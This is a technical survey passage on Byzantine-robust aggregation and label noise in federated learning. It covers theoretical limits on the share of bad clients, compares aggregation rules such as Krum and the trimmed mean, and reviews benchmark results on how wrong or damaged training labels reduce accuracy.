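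Their own measure lets the disagreement grow with the average gradient. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of honest clients, $g_i(\theta)$ the gradient of client $i$, and $\bar g(\theta)$ the average gradient of the honest clients. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|g_i(\theta)-\bar g(\theta)\|^2\;\le\; G^2+B^2\,\|\bar g(\theta)\|^2 .$$

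At the best model for the honest clients, their average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ must be large enough to cover any disagreement that remains there. $B^2$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. The two-client example satisfies the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients are Byzantine. For any algorithm, Allouah and colleagues prove that a guarantee on the error is possible only if

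$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

When $B=0$, the limit on the fraction of bad clients is the classical one half. It falls to one third for $B^2=1$, one quarter for $B^2=2$ and one tenth for $B^2=8$.

Below the limit, some error remains however long the training lasts. The smallest error $\varepsilon$ that an algorithm can guarantee is at least

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f} ,$$

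where $\varepsilon$ is the excess of the honest clients' average loss over its minimum, and $\mu$ describes how strongly that loss curves upwards around the minimum. The table shows this floor for 20 clients, in units of $G^2/8\mu$.

| Byzantine clients | Share of clients | Floor if $B^2=0$ | Floor if $B^2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.214 | 0.375 |
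| 4 | 20% | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.500 | no guarantee |
| 9 | 45% | 4.500 | no guarantee |

Going from one Byzantine client to four raises the floor sixteenfold when $B^2=2$ and sixfold when $B^2=0$. A system can therefore lose most of its accuracy well before it reaches the breakdown point.

The proof again uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. There are 20 clients, five of which are bad. The first five clients have their lowest loss at a model $z$ far from 0. The last five have an equally steep loss that is lowest at 0. The middle ten also have their lowest loss at 0, but their loss is almost flat, so they send gradients close to zero whatever the current model is.

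The server is given only the number of honest clients, fifteen out of twenty. If the honest clients are the middle ten and the last five, the best model is 0. If they are the first five and the middle ten, the best model is close to $z$, because moving there raises the middle clients' loss only slightly. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its model is wrong in at least one of them. The middle ten are honest in both, but their gradients are too weak to determine which of the other two groups of five is honest.

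The formula for the limit follows from how flat the middle group's losses may be. If they are completely flat and the last group is honest, then $f$ of the $n-f$ honest clients send the same non-zero gradient and the other $n-2f$ send zero. The average squared distance from the mean gradient then equals $(n-2f)/f$ times the squared mean gradient. The condition allows this if $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$, which rearranges to $f/n\ge 1/(2+B^2)$. In the example, $(n-2f)/f=(20-10)/5=2$, so $B^2=2$ is just enough. As the middle losses become flatter, the proof can place $z$ farther away, and the error grows without bound.

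The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that the algorithm fails for some set of clients with the given $G$ and $B$ but may succeed for others. It also assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of neural networks. For other smooth losses, Allouah and colleagues derive a similar lower bound on the squared norm of the gradient at the final model. This gradient would be zero if training had fully succeeded.

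Nor can an engineer simply look up $B$ for a dataset. Finding it exactly would mean comparing the clients' gradients at every possible model, so the researchers approximated it from 101 models along a straight line. Several pairs of $G$ and $B$ can also describe the same data, since a larger $B$ may allow a smaller $G$. For convex losses, a general formula gives a value of $B^2$ that is always large enough:

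$$B^2=\frac{2L_{\max}}{\mu}-1,$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss. If it is ten times $\mu$, then $B^2=19$ and the limit is 1/21, or less than 5% of clients. The real tolerance may be much higher, because the formula can overstate $B$.

### Failure near one quarter on handwritten digits

Allouah and colleagues looked for an early breakdown by training logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, on a tenth of the MNIST digits. Ten honest clients held one digit class each, and the researchers added between one and nine Byzantine clients, which reversed the sign of their gradients. They tried four robust aggregation rules: the median, the trimmed mean (which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging), the geometric median and Krum (which picks one update close to many others). Before applying each rule, the server used nearest-neighbour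 mixing, which averages every update with those most similar to it.

All four rules failed at about one quarter Byzantine clients, far short of one half. The paper reports the failure just above one quarter in its main text and just below in its appendix. These accounts differ by a single client, since the design allowed no fraction between 23.1% (three Byzantine clients) and 28.6% (four). The published curves show the best training loss of each run, so the failure cannot be explained by runs that started well and later got worse.

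The result fits the theory but does not confirm the formula, because the researchers did not compare the point of failure with a separately measured $B$. Extreme differences between clients don't always cause training to fail so early. In a least-squares task with ten clients, three were Byzantine and the seven honest ones held one data point each. Training with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean still succeeded against four attacks.

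### What practical aggregation rules guarantee

The limit of $1/(2+B^2)$ holds for the best conceivable algorithm, and the known aggregation rules fall short of it. Their quality depends on a robustness coefficient $\kappa$. If the server combines the clients' updates into $\hat x$ and the honest updates have the mean $\bar x$, then $\kappa$ is a number for which

$$\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2$$

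holds whatever the bad clients send and whichever clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ means that the output stays closer to the honest mean. Allouah and colleagues prove that training converges, up to an error floor, if $\kappa B^2<1$. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. A rule that reached this value would tolerate every fraction up to $1/(2+B^2)$, but nobody has found one. Nearest-neighbour mixing brings several rules within a constant factor of it. They then achieve an error of the right order, but only up to a lower fraction of bad clients.

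*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to MultiKrum, which practitioners often prefer to Krum even though it had no proof of robustness. Both rules score each update by its average squared distance to the $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself. Krum returns the update with the lowest score, while MultiKrum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

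The new bounds show that MultiKrum is robust as long as fewer than half of the clients are bad. With 20 clients, four of them bad, MultiKrum's smallest valid robustness coefficient is between 1.33 and 4.43 if it averages 16 updates. Krum's is between 1.29 and 7.77. No aggregation rule can have a coefficient below 0.33. Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds don't show whether MultiKrum or Krum is better in the worst case.

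The convergence theorem for heterogeneous data requires the coefficient $\kappa$ to be small enough, not just finite. When $B^2=2$, $\kappa$ must be below 0.5. With one Byzantine client among 20, the proven upper bound on MultiKrum's $\kappa$ is about 1.9, which is too high to apply the theorem. With two or more, the lower bound is at least 0.5, so a sharper analysis of MultiKrum on its own could not make the theorem apply. MultiKrum may still train well in such a system without this guarantee.

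The outlook is better when all clients draw their examples from the same source. Yin and colleagues study this case with a fixed amount of data, so that honest clients differ only by chance. If each of $n$ clients holds $s$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the clients is Byzantine, the best achievable error in the parameters is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt s}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

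leaving aside logarithms and the number of parameters. The $1/\sqrt n$ is the ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The $\alpha$ is the price of the bad clients, and adding clients does not reduce it if the bad share stays the same. With 100 clients, 10% Byzantine ones add about as much error as sampling alone, so they roughly double the total. Four times as much data per client halves both parts.

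The trimmed mean reaches this rate for strongly convex losses. The median has an additional error of order $1/s$, which matters when each client holds few examples relative to the number of clients, as is often the case with phones. More data per client shrinks this error but cannot remove the error floor of Allouah and colleagues, because $G^2$ also measures lasting differences between the clients.

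### Poisoned data against invented gradients

In Allouah and colleagues' proof, each bad client could follow the training procedure exactly, on data that produce the required loss, and none sends an invented gradient. If attackers can choose their own data freely, restricting them to those data therefore does not by itself raise the limit on the fraction of bad clients.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether protection against Byzantine clients is excessive if the real threat is poisoned data. They measure the differences between honest clients with a constant $\zeta^2$, which plays the role of $G^2$ with $B=0$. Against $f$ clients with arbitrarily poisoned data, they prove that no method which learns from the clients' gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

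$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

They then show that a form of the trimmed mean achieves the same order of error even against Byzantine clients, provided their share stays clearly below one half. In this method, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. The error may still differ by a constant factor.

The same paper also covers bad examples spread over all clients. Suppose $f$ of $n$ clients have completely poisoned data, and every other client has $b$ bad examples among its $m$. The best achievable error is then of the order

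$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary within one client. To reach it, clients also apply a robust rule to their own examples before sending anything. The formula separates two cases with the same overall share of bad data. If 10% of the clients are entirely bad, the error grows with $0.1\,\zeta^2$, and if every client has 10% bad examples, it grows with $0.1\,\sigma^2$. Concentrated corruption is therefore worse when clients differ greatly from one another, as Farhadkhani and colleagues expect in practice. When clients are alike but their examples vary widely, spread-out corruption can do more harm.

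### When plain averaging does better

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite recommendation for a narrower threat, in which poisoned clients change labels but leave the inputs alone. Plain averaging then has a bounded error for any poisoned fraction below 100%, and its error bound is smaller than those of the robust rules when clients' data differ enough.

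Farhadkhani and colleagues set no limit on a poisoned client's gradient, since arbitrary data can make it arbitrarily large. Peng, Li and colleagues assume that the gradient stays within a distance $A$ of the honest average, and they prove that this holds for softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. In that model, the gradient of one example is at most twice the size of its input, whatever the label is, so a false label can turn the gradient in a wrong direction but cannot make it arbitrarily large.

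The proof suggests that the inputs matter more than the labels. If the clients' training software restricted every pixel to a fixed range, even fabricated images could not produce arbitrarily large gradients in softmax regression. A Byzantine client could ignore this restriction, and a single such client can ruin a plain average.

Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients and $\xi$ the largest distance of any honest gradient from the honest average. The error that remains after long training, measured as a squared gradient, is then of the following order:

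$$\text{plain averaging: } \delta^2A^2,\qquad \text{robust rules: } \rho^2\xi^2 .$$

Much as $\kappa$ does, $\rho$ measures how close a robust rule stays to the honest average. The paper uses the argument of two indistinguishable groups to prove that $\rho$ exists only for $\delta$ below one half. For the trimmed mean, $\rho$ grows in proportion to $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, so the bound becomes infinite as $\delta$ approaches one half. For FABA, a rule that removes the most distant updates one at a time, the bound becomes infinite as $\delta$ approaches one third.

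If every honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has, $\xi$ becomes as large as $A$, up to a constant factor. Plain averaging then has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, and the paper proves that no method can achieve a better order without knowing which clients are honest. When 30% of clients are poisoned, the trimmed mean's error bound is about 6 times as large as plain averaging's, and FABA's is 100 times as large, ignoring constants.

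These factors compare guarantees, and a rule may do much better than its guarantee. When few clients are poisoned, the trimmed mean and FABA have bounds of the same order as averaging. A bounded error can be too large to be useful. The theorem still applies if 90% of the clients have false labels, but it does not guarantee that the resulting model recognises anything. The formulas of the two papers are not directly comparable, since $\zeta^2$ is an average over the honest clients and $\xi$ is the distance of the most unusual one.

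The experiments are more informative about actual accuracy. Peng, Li and colleagues trained small neural networks on MNIST with ten clients, one of them poisoned. This client changed each digit label $b$ to $9-b$ with a fixed probability. A Dirichlet parameter controlled how skewed the clients' data was, with smaller values giving more skew. The table shows accuracy for some combinations of these settings. It includes two more defences: centered clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the average, and LFighter, which looks for a small, dense cluster of gradients and discards it.

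| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped by the poisoned client | Plain average | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

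When clients had similar data, all the rules did almost equally well. At the most extreme skew, plain averaging came first at every flipping probability. Even with no flipped labels, the trimmed mean scored 14.5 points less than plain averaging, which suggests that removing outliers was itself harmful. When only one client holds a certain digit, its honest update is an outlier, and removing it discards much of what the model could have learned about that digit.

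The best rule changes between these extremes. At a parameter of 0.1 and with all labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat plain averaging by about 11 points. At 0.03 under the same attack, LFighter still led plain averaging by almost 11 points, but FABA fell behind it. Plain averaging won at 0.03 when the poisoned client flipped 80% or fewer of its labels. Greater skew therefore does not always favor averaging, and the outcome also depends on the strength of the attack.

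The researchers saw a similar pattern in other tests with one class per client, where the poisoned client either flipped labels in the same way or switched each to the class with the lowest probability under the current global model. All rules lost accuracy, but plain averaging lost the least, both on MNIST and with a larger network on CIFAR-10. It generally still did best with two or three poisoned clients out of ten. But with evenly mixed data and a linear model, it was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. Someone choosing a rule would need to know how skewed the data are and, above all, whether an attacker can change only labels.

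### Memory of single examples

Farhadkhani and colleagues found that poisoned data and Byzantine clients have matching effects on optimisation, meaning how well the model fits the honest clients' data. They assume that clients draw new examples in every round. When training sets are fixed, a model can also fit the training examples better than new ones, and the two threats differ in their effect on this gap.

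Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, study this through stability: how much the loss on any one example can change if someone replaces a single honest training example. The less it changes, the smaller the gap between performance on training data and on new data can be. For convex losses and an aggregation rule called SMEA, which averages the $n-f$ updates that agree best, bad clients add instability of the order

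$$\text{poisoned data: } \frac{f}{n-f},\qquad \text{Byzantine clients: } \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}} .$$

The proof for Byzantine clients covers fractions from one third up to one half. With 15 clients, the two expressions are 0.5 and 1 if five clients are bad, and 0.88 and 2.65 if seven are.

Byzantine clients have an advantage over data poisoners because they can adapt during training. In the proof, they watch the honest updates and change their behaviour as soon as one training example differs, which sends the model in another direction. A poisoner has to choose the corrupted data before training starts, and the resulting gradients are still those of an ordinary loss. In a small simulation with 15 clients, Boudou and colleagues also found that Byzantine clients did more harm than poisoners when fewer than one third of clients were bad, but it is not known whether that gap is more than a constant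 factor.

This result means that a test with only poisoned data can miss some of the damage that Byzantine clients could do to accuracy on new examples. The breakdown point is still one half for both threats if the poisoned data may be arbitrary.

### How many wrong labels leave the truth visible?

Limits on the number of bad clients are of little use when every client mislabels some of its data. The fraction of corrupted clients is then 100%, which is beyond any breakdown point, yet the model may still learn well because the mistakes are not coordinated.

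*On the Impact of Label Noise in Federated Learning* (Ke, Huang and Liu, 2023) derives an upper bound on generalisation error that rises linearly with the sum of the clients' noise levels. In the paper's experiments, accuracy also fell linearly with noise. The bound has no fraction at which learning suddenly becomes impossible, but the true error could still stay low and then rise steeply while remaining below the bound. The sum also doesn't show how the wrong labels are distributed among clients.

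A different kind of limit is the noise rate at which the true class stops being the most common label. Below that rate, a server that could see unlimited labels for each kind of input could recover the true class by choosing the most common one. With $C$ classes, symmetric noise at rate $\rho$ gives each wrong label a share of $\rho/(C-1)$, so the limit is $(C-1)/C$, or 90% for ten classes. For pair-flip noise, it is one half. If the experimenter redraws labels from all classes, including the true one, the true class stays the most common under symmetric noise at any nominal rate below 100%.

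The pattern of errors across clients matters more than the pattern within each one. Suppose ten clients hold the same number of cat images. Three label them correctly, and each of the other seven gives all its cats a wrong label that no other client uses. The correct label then covers 30% of the cats and each wrong label covers 10%, so "cat" is still the most common label. If all seven used "dog" instead, "dog" would be the most common, at 70%. The Byzantine limit of one half allows for this kind of coordination, which accidental errors often lack.

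One class can be mostly mislabeled even when the overall noise rate is low. Suppose a dataset has ten equal classes, 60% of the cats are labeled "dog", and the other nine classes are labeled correctly. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, but the most common label for a cat is "dog". The correct label has to be the most common one for every class and, if errors depend on the input, for every kind of image.

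Near the limit, the lead of the true class becomes too small to detect in a finite dataset. The table gives rough estimates of how many labels are needed to distinguish the true class from one particular wrong class. The estimates assume ten classes and independent labels for interchangeable images, and the threshold is a lead of two standard errors.

| Noise | Share of true label | Share of most common wrong label | Labels needed |
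|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 5 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 90 |
| Symmetric, 89% | 11% | 9.9% | 6,800 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 60% | 40% | 96 |
| Pair-flip, 49% | 51% | 49% | 10,000 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At 89% symmetric noise, just below the theoretical limit of 90%, even a method that treated all cats as interchangeable would have too few labels. In practice the images differ, and each usually has only one label. The model must work out which images belong together while it learns from the wrong labels, but a large network can instead memorise each label separately. If it does, the majority label among similar images has no influence on what it learns about any one of them.

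## How fast does accuracy fall when labels are wrong by accident?

In tests that also included a run on clean labels, plain federated averaging lost between 10 and 56 points of accuracy when about 40% of the labels were wrong by accident. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on how the classes are spread across the clients, which wrong labels the images get and how long training lasts.

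### Doubling the share of wrong labels

FNBench, a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, covers the widest range of conditions. In each round, ten of its 100 clients take part, and each makes five passes through its own data. Training usually lasts 120 rounds for images and 60 for text. The usual score is F1 on a clean test set, averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs.

Six datasets cover three kinds of label error. The researchers added artificial errors to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AGNews, a set of 120,000 news texts in four classes. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain human annotators' mistakes, and Clothing1M contains errors from automatic labelling.

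In the artificial tests, the clients' noise rates range from 0 to 40% or from 0 to 80%, so about 20% or 40% of all labels are wrong, respectively. The images are divided among the clients either by a Dirichlet draw with parameter 1.0 or 0.5, or by shards, which give each client at most five classes of CIFAR-10 or 20 of CIFAR-100. The table shows the F1 scores of federated averaging.

| Task and split | Symmetric, 20% wrong overall | Symmetric, 40% wrong overall | Loss in points | Pair-flip, 20% wrong overall |
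|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 73.4% | 54.2% | 19.2 | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 62.7% | 44.5% | 18.2 | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, shards | 60.1% | 38.7% | 21.4 | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 40.1% | 27.2% | 12.9 | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 39.6% | 26.1% | 13.5 | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-100, shards | 32.3% | 20.5% | 11.9 | 34.5% |
| AGNews, Dirichlet 1.0 | 63.1% | 58.8% | 4.4 | 59.6% |

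Doubling the number of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and about 13 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much lower to begin with, so on both tasks it fell by roughly a third of its starting value.

The text task lost only 4 points, but this doesn't show that text tolerates noise better than images do. AGNews has four classes, and the researchers trained a small text model on it instead of a deep image network. If their symmetric noise picks each new label from all four classes, including the true one, the real error rates are also only 15% and 30%.

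None of these artificial tests includes a run with clean labels, so the accuracy lost to the first 20% of wrong labels is unknown. On CIFAR-10 with the milder Dirichlet split, if accuracy with clean labels were 76%, the first 20% of wrong labels would have lowered it by less than 3 points and the next 20% by 19, which would suggest a threshold somewhere between 20% and 40%. The two drops would be about equal if accuracy with clean labels were 93%.

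### The loss from clean labels

Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provide the missing comparison in *FedNoisy*. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients for 500 rounds and averaged the accuracy over the last ten rounds. In the runs below, one noise rate applies to the whole dataset.

| How the images are divided | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise | 40% pair-flip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
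| Evenly | 90.8% | 65.1% | 57.9% |
| Unequal amounts per client | 91.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Three classes per client | 73.1% | 33.0% | 44.1% |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 78.7% | 30.4% | 42.0% |

With symmetric noise, accuracy falls by 26 points when every client has the same mix of classes, but by 40 and 48 points when the classes are skewed. Noise and skew together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. With three classes per client, skew alone lowers accuracy by 18 points and noise alone by 26. Adding these drops would give an accuracy of 47% with both, but it was 33%. Unequal amounts of data made almost no difference.

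Pair-flip noise did more harm than symmetric noise when the data were evenly divided, as expected from its weaker signal, but symmetric noise did more harm when the classes were skewed. Liang and colleagues suspect that class imbalance caused the reversal.

An example shows how imbalance could have this effect. Suppose a client has 200 dogs and 10 cats, and 40% of its labels change to one of the nine other classes at random. About 9 dogs are then labelled "cat", while only 6 cats keep that label, so most of the client's "cat" labels are wrong. Symmetric noise does this to every class that is rare at the client. Pair-flip noise moves all the mislabelled dogs to a single class, which leaves the other rare classes much cleaner.

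Peng and colleagues measured this effect in tests where 40% of each client's labels were wrong. Among labels that a client used less than half as often as the clients did overall, 53% were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100.

The reversal does not always occur. In FNBench, pair-flip noise was milder than symmetric noise on all the Dirichlet splits of images, but on the CIFAR-10 shards, accuracy was almost 6 points lower with pair-flip noise.

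### Is the decline a straight line?

Ke, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning*, concluded that accuracy falls in proportion to the share of wrong labels, consistent with the linear error bound they had derived. In their main test, they split MNIST evenly between two clients and set each client's noise rate separately, from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 100 combinations. A straight line fitted to the results explained 98% of the variation in accuracy.

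A straight line can fit this well even when the relationship is noticeably curved. If the noise rates are spread evenly over a range and the accuracy loss grows with the rate to the power of 1.5, a straight line also explains about 98% of the variation, yet accuracy falls more than twice as much over the last third of the range as over the first.

Ke and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 with four and with fifteen clients. They kept noise rates at or below 8% because an earlier case study had found that human raters had an error rate of about 4.8%. Accuracy again fell roughly linearly with noise for federated averaging and two variants of it, but rates this low could not reveal a threshold at 20% or 50%. They also report that some results looked like two joined lines, with accuracy falling faster above a certain noise level, but they do not give that level.

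Liang and colleagues raised the noise in steps of ten percentage points, up to 70% for symmetric noise. When the data was evenly divided, each step lowered accuracy more than the one before, but when classes were skewed, accuracy dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Some levelling is unavoidable because random guessing among ten equal classes gives 10% accuracy.

FNBench has no runs with clean labels, but its tests with human errors can serve as a lower limit on clean accuracy. They use the same images and the same kinds of split, with about 40% of the labels wrong, so training on clean labels should do at least as well. The table compares these scores with the clean score found by extending a straight line through the two results with artificial errors to zero errors.

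| Task and split | Clean score required by a straight line | Score with 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 1.0 | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet 0.5 | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, shards | 81.5% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 1.0 | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 53.1% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100, shards | 44.2% | 44.2% |

On both Dirichlet splits of CIFAR-100, accuracy with clean labels should be above the straight line. Corrupting the first 20% of labels would then lower accuracy more than corrupting the next 20%, which matches the flattening that Liang and colleagues saw with skewed classes.

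On CIFAR-10, the lower limit is consistent with both possibilities. With the milder Dirichlet split, however, a straight-line decline would have to start from 92.6% accuracy with clean labels, which is more than Liang and colleagues reached even with evenly divided data, so the decline there probably gets steeper as noise increases. Accuracy fell gradually in all the experiments, but a single figure for the points lost per percentage point of wrong labels would be misleading.

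### Slower learning, then memorisation

Wrong labels do harm in two ways, and which one dominates depends on how long training lasts. Early on, they weaken the signal from the correct labels. Suppose client $k$ has symmetric noise at rate $\rho_k$. For an image of true class $y$, let $g_j$ be the correction to the network if the label is $j$. The average correction is

$$(1-\rho_k)\,g_y+\frac{\rho_k}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq y}g_j=\left(1-\frac{\rho_kC}{C-1}\right)g_y+\frac{\rho_k}{C-1}\sum_{j=1}^{C}g_j .$$

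The last sum treats all classes alike, so only the $g_y$ term trains the network to recognize what the image shows. For ten classes, its strength is 1 with clean labels, 5/9 at 40% noise and 1/9 at 80%. The network can still learn the right answer, but it needs more steps. Ke and colleagues did find that the clients' error on their own training data fell more slowly when more labels were wrong.

Many of the FNBench runs probably stopped while the model was still learning. Jiang and colleagues varied the batch size, which is the number of examples a client uses for each correction. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, federated averaging scored 79.5% with batches of 32, 73.4% with 64 and 64.3% with 128. At these batch sizes, a client with 500 images makes about 80, 40 and 20 corrections per round. The 15-point difference between the smallest and largest batches is almost as large as the loss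 from doubling the share of wrong labels.

The second kind of harm is memorisation. Once the network fits most of the correctly labelled examples, those examples produce only small corrections. The wrong labels still produce large corrections, so the network begins to fit them too. In Ke and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy declined after about 20 rounds, and it declined more when more labels were wrong.

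Averaging the clients' models does not prevent memorisation of wrong labels. Peng and colleagues trained networks on half of every client's data. On CIFAR-10, the networks reproduced 36% of the artificial errors they had trained on, but only 5% of those they had not seen. On CIFAR-100, they reproduced 59% of the errors they had trained on and 0.6% of the unseen ones. Most of the trained-on errors they reproduced were therefore memorised, not the result of a general pattern.

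In FNBench, the early peak in accuracy no longer appeared consistently when clients had different noise rates, whether or not the classes were skewed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the damage.

The missing peak has at least two possible explanations. Clients with few wrong labels may keep improving the global model enough to offset the harm from clients that memorise their wrong labels. The benchmark's main runs may also be too short for a peak to appear. With ten of 100 clients in each round, 120 rounds of training use each image about 60 times on average. In Peng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with artificial noise, all clients took part in each of 200 rounds, so training used every image 1,000 times. Nobody has tested clients with different noise rates on that longer schedule.

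Jiang and colleagues looked for another explanation in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image before assigning a class. With more noise, these lists varied in fewer independent directions. This effect, called dimensional collapse, makes classes harder to tell apart. A penalty against it raised the score of federated averaging from 73.4% to 75.7% in the test with 20% symmetric noise. The modest gain suggests that collapse is at most part of the cause, or that the penalty only partly corrects it.

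### Many slightly bad clients or a few very bad ones

In the formula for the average correction, the useful part shrinks in proportion to $\rho_k$. If clients have equal amounts of data and the same mix of classes, the average over all of them therefore depends only on the overall noise rate, not on which clients hold the wrong labels. For example, the useful signal is 5/9 whether ten clients each have 40% wrong labels or five are clean and the other five have 80% wrong labels.

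This holds exactly for one small correction per round, and approximately in some experiments. In Ke and colleagues' two-client test, the overall share of wrong labels explained nearly all the variation in accuracy, so it made little difference whether one client or both had the errors. Liang and colleagues compared a fixed error rate of 40% with rates drawn between 30% and 50% for each client. With evenly divided data, accuracy was 65.1% with the fixed rate and 65.5% with the varied rates.

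With skewed classes, accuracy was much lower under the second design, falling from 33.0% to 17.3% with three classes per client and from 30.4% to 26.1% on the Dirichlet split. The second design also restricted each client's wrong labels to the classes that client held, so the different noise rates may not be the cause. With three classes per client, symmetric noise can then change a label to only two others.

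Skew can make concentrated noise harmful even without that restriction. If one client holds most of the cat images and most of the wrong labels, the errors fall mainly on cats, and the other clients can do little to correct them. If that client instead holds a mix of all classes, the others still supply correct examples of each.

Noise concentrated in some clients can also leave enough clean clients to keep the model accurate, as the small accuracy losses in the *FedSIR* test with seven clean clients suggest.

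When only some clients take part in each round, unequal noise rates also make the average noise rate vary from round to round. If the rates of 100 clients range from 0 to 80% and the server draws ten clients at random, the average rate in most rounds is between 26% and 54%.

### Damaged images do less harm until few intact ones remain

Li, Funk and colleagues tested images that were damaged but correctly labelled. They strongly blurred every image or altered its contrast in 15 of 20 clients, so 75% of all training images were damaged. They chose the distortions that do the most harm. The table shows the accuracy of federated averaging when the data are evenly divided.

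| Dataset | Intact images | 75% damaged | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.3% | 88.1% | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 78.6% | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 44.6% | 20.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 94.7% | 67.4% | 27.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 53.3% | 24.3% | 28.9 |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 87.7% | 54.8% | 32.9 |

Accuracy falls by 4 to 33 points for the same share of damaged images. A trouser leg is still recognisable in a blurred picture, but tissue samples may differ only in fine texture, which blurring removes.

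The researchers then varied how many images were damaged within the 15 affected clients. For this test they used FedNova, a variant of federated averaging that adjusts for clients doing different amounts of training.

| Damaged images in affected clients | Damaged images overall | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 89.0% | 62.7% |
| 80% | 60% | 88.9% | 61.0% |
| 100% | 75% | 81.5% | 49.5% |

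With 60% of all images damaged, accuracy was within 4 points of the clean score on both datasets. Raising the damaged share to 75% lowered accuracy by a further 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100. This sharp drop may be due to the smaller share of intact images overall, or to the affected clients having no intact images left. Because the experiment changed both at once, it cannot separate their effects.

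Damaged images are often less harmful than wrong labels because they don't contradict the intact ones. The network can still learn something correct from a blurred photo of a cat labeled "cat", but training on a clear one labeled "dog" works against what it learns from other examples.

Li, Funk and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N in the same set-up, which allows a rough comparison between labelling errors and damaged images. With evenly divided data, human errors in about 40% of labels lowered federated averaging's accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Damaging nearly twice as many images lowered accuracy slightly less on CIFAR-10 but considerably more on CIFAR-100, where telling similar classes apart may depend more on detail.

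### How real labelling errors arise

Jiang and colleagues list several ways in which clients end up with wrong labels, none of which selects the wrong class at random. A client may take labels from website keywords or an imperfect model. It may lack the expertise to label medical images, hire cheap annotators, or put little effort into labelling if it gains nothing from taking part.

*FedLID* (Kang, Hu and Li) therefore builds artificial label noise from a neural network's mistakes. It trains a network on clean data to moderate accuracy, about 60% for CIFAR-10. It then selects a fixed share of each client's images and relabels each one as one of the wrong classes the network rates most probable, so a picture of a cat is more likely to be labelled a dog than a lorry.

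This makes the wrong labels more plausible, but the mislabeled images are still chosen at random, whereas human annotators make more mistakes on unclear pictures. Ke and colleagues imitated that in one test by using a classifier's errors as labels, so that difficult images were more often wrong. Their text gives error rates of 10% to 40% for this test, but the figure gives 1% to 4%, which makes the result hard to use.

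Tests with real labeling errors avoid these problems. In the versions of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N used in these tests, paid online workers mislabeled 40.2% of the images in each dataset. These are the noisiest of several available versions, so they don't represent an ordinary annotation project. They allow a direct comparison because correct labels exist for the same images.

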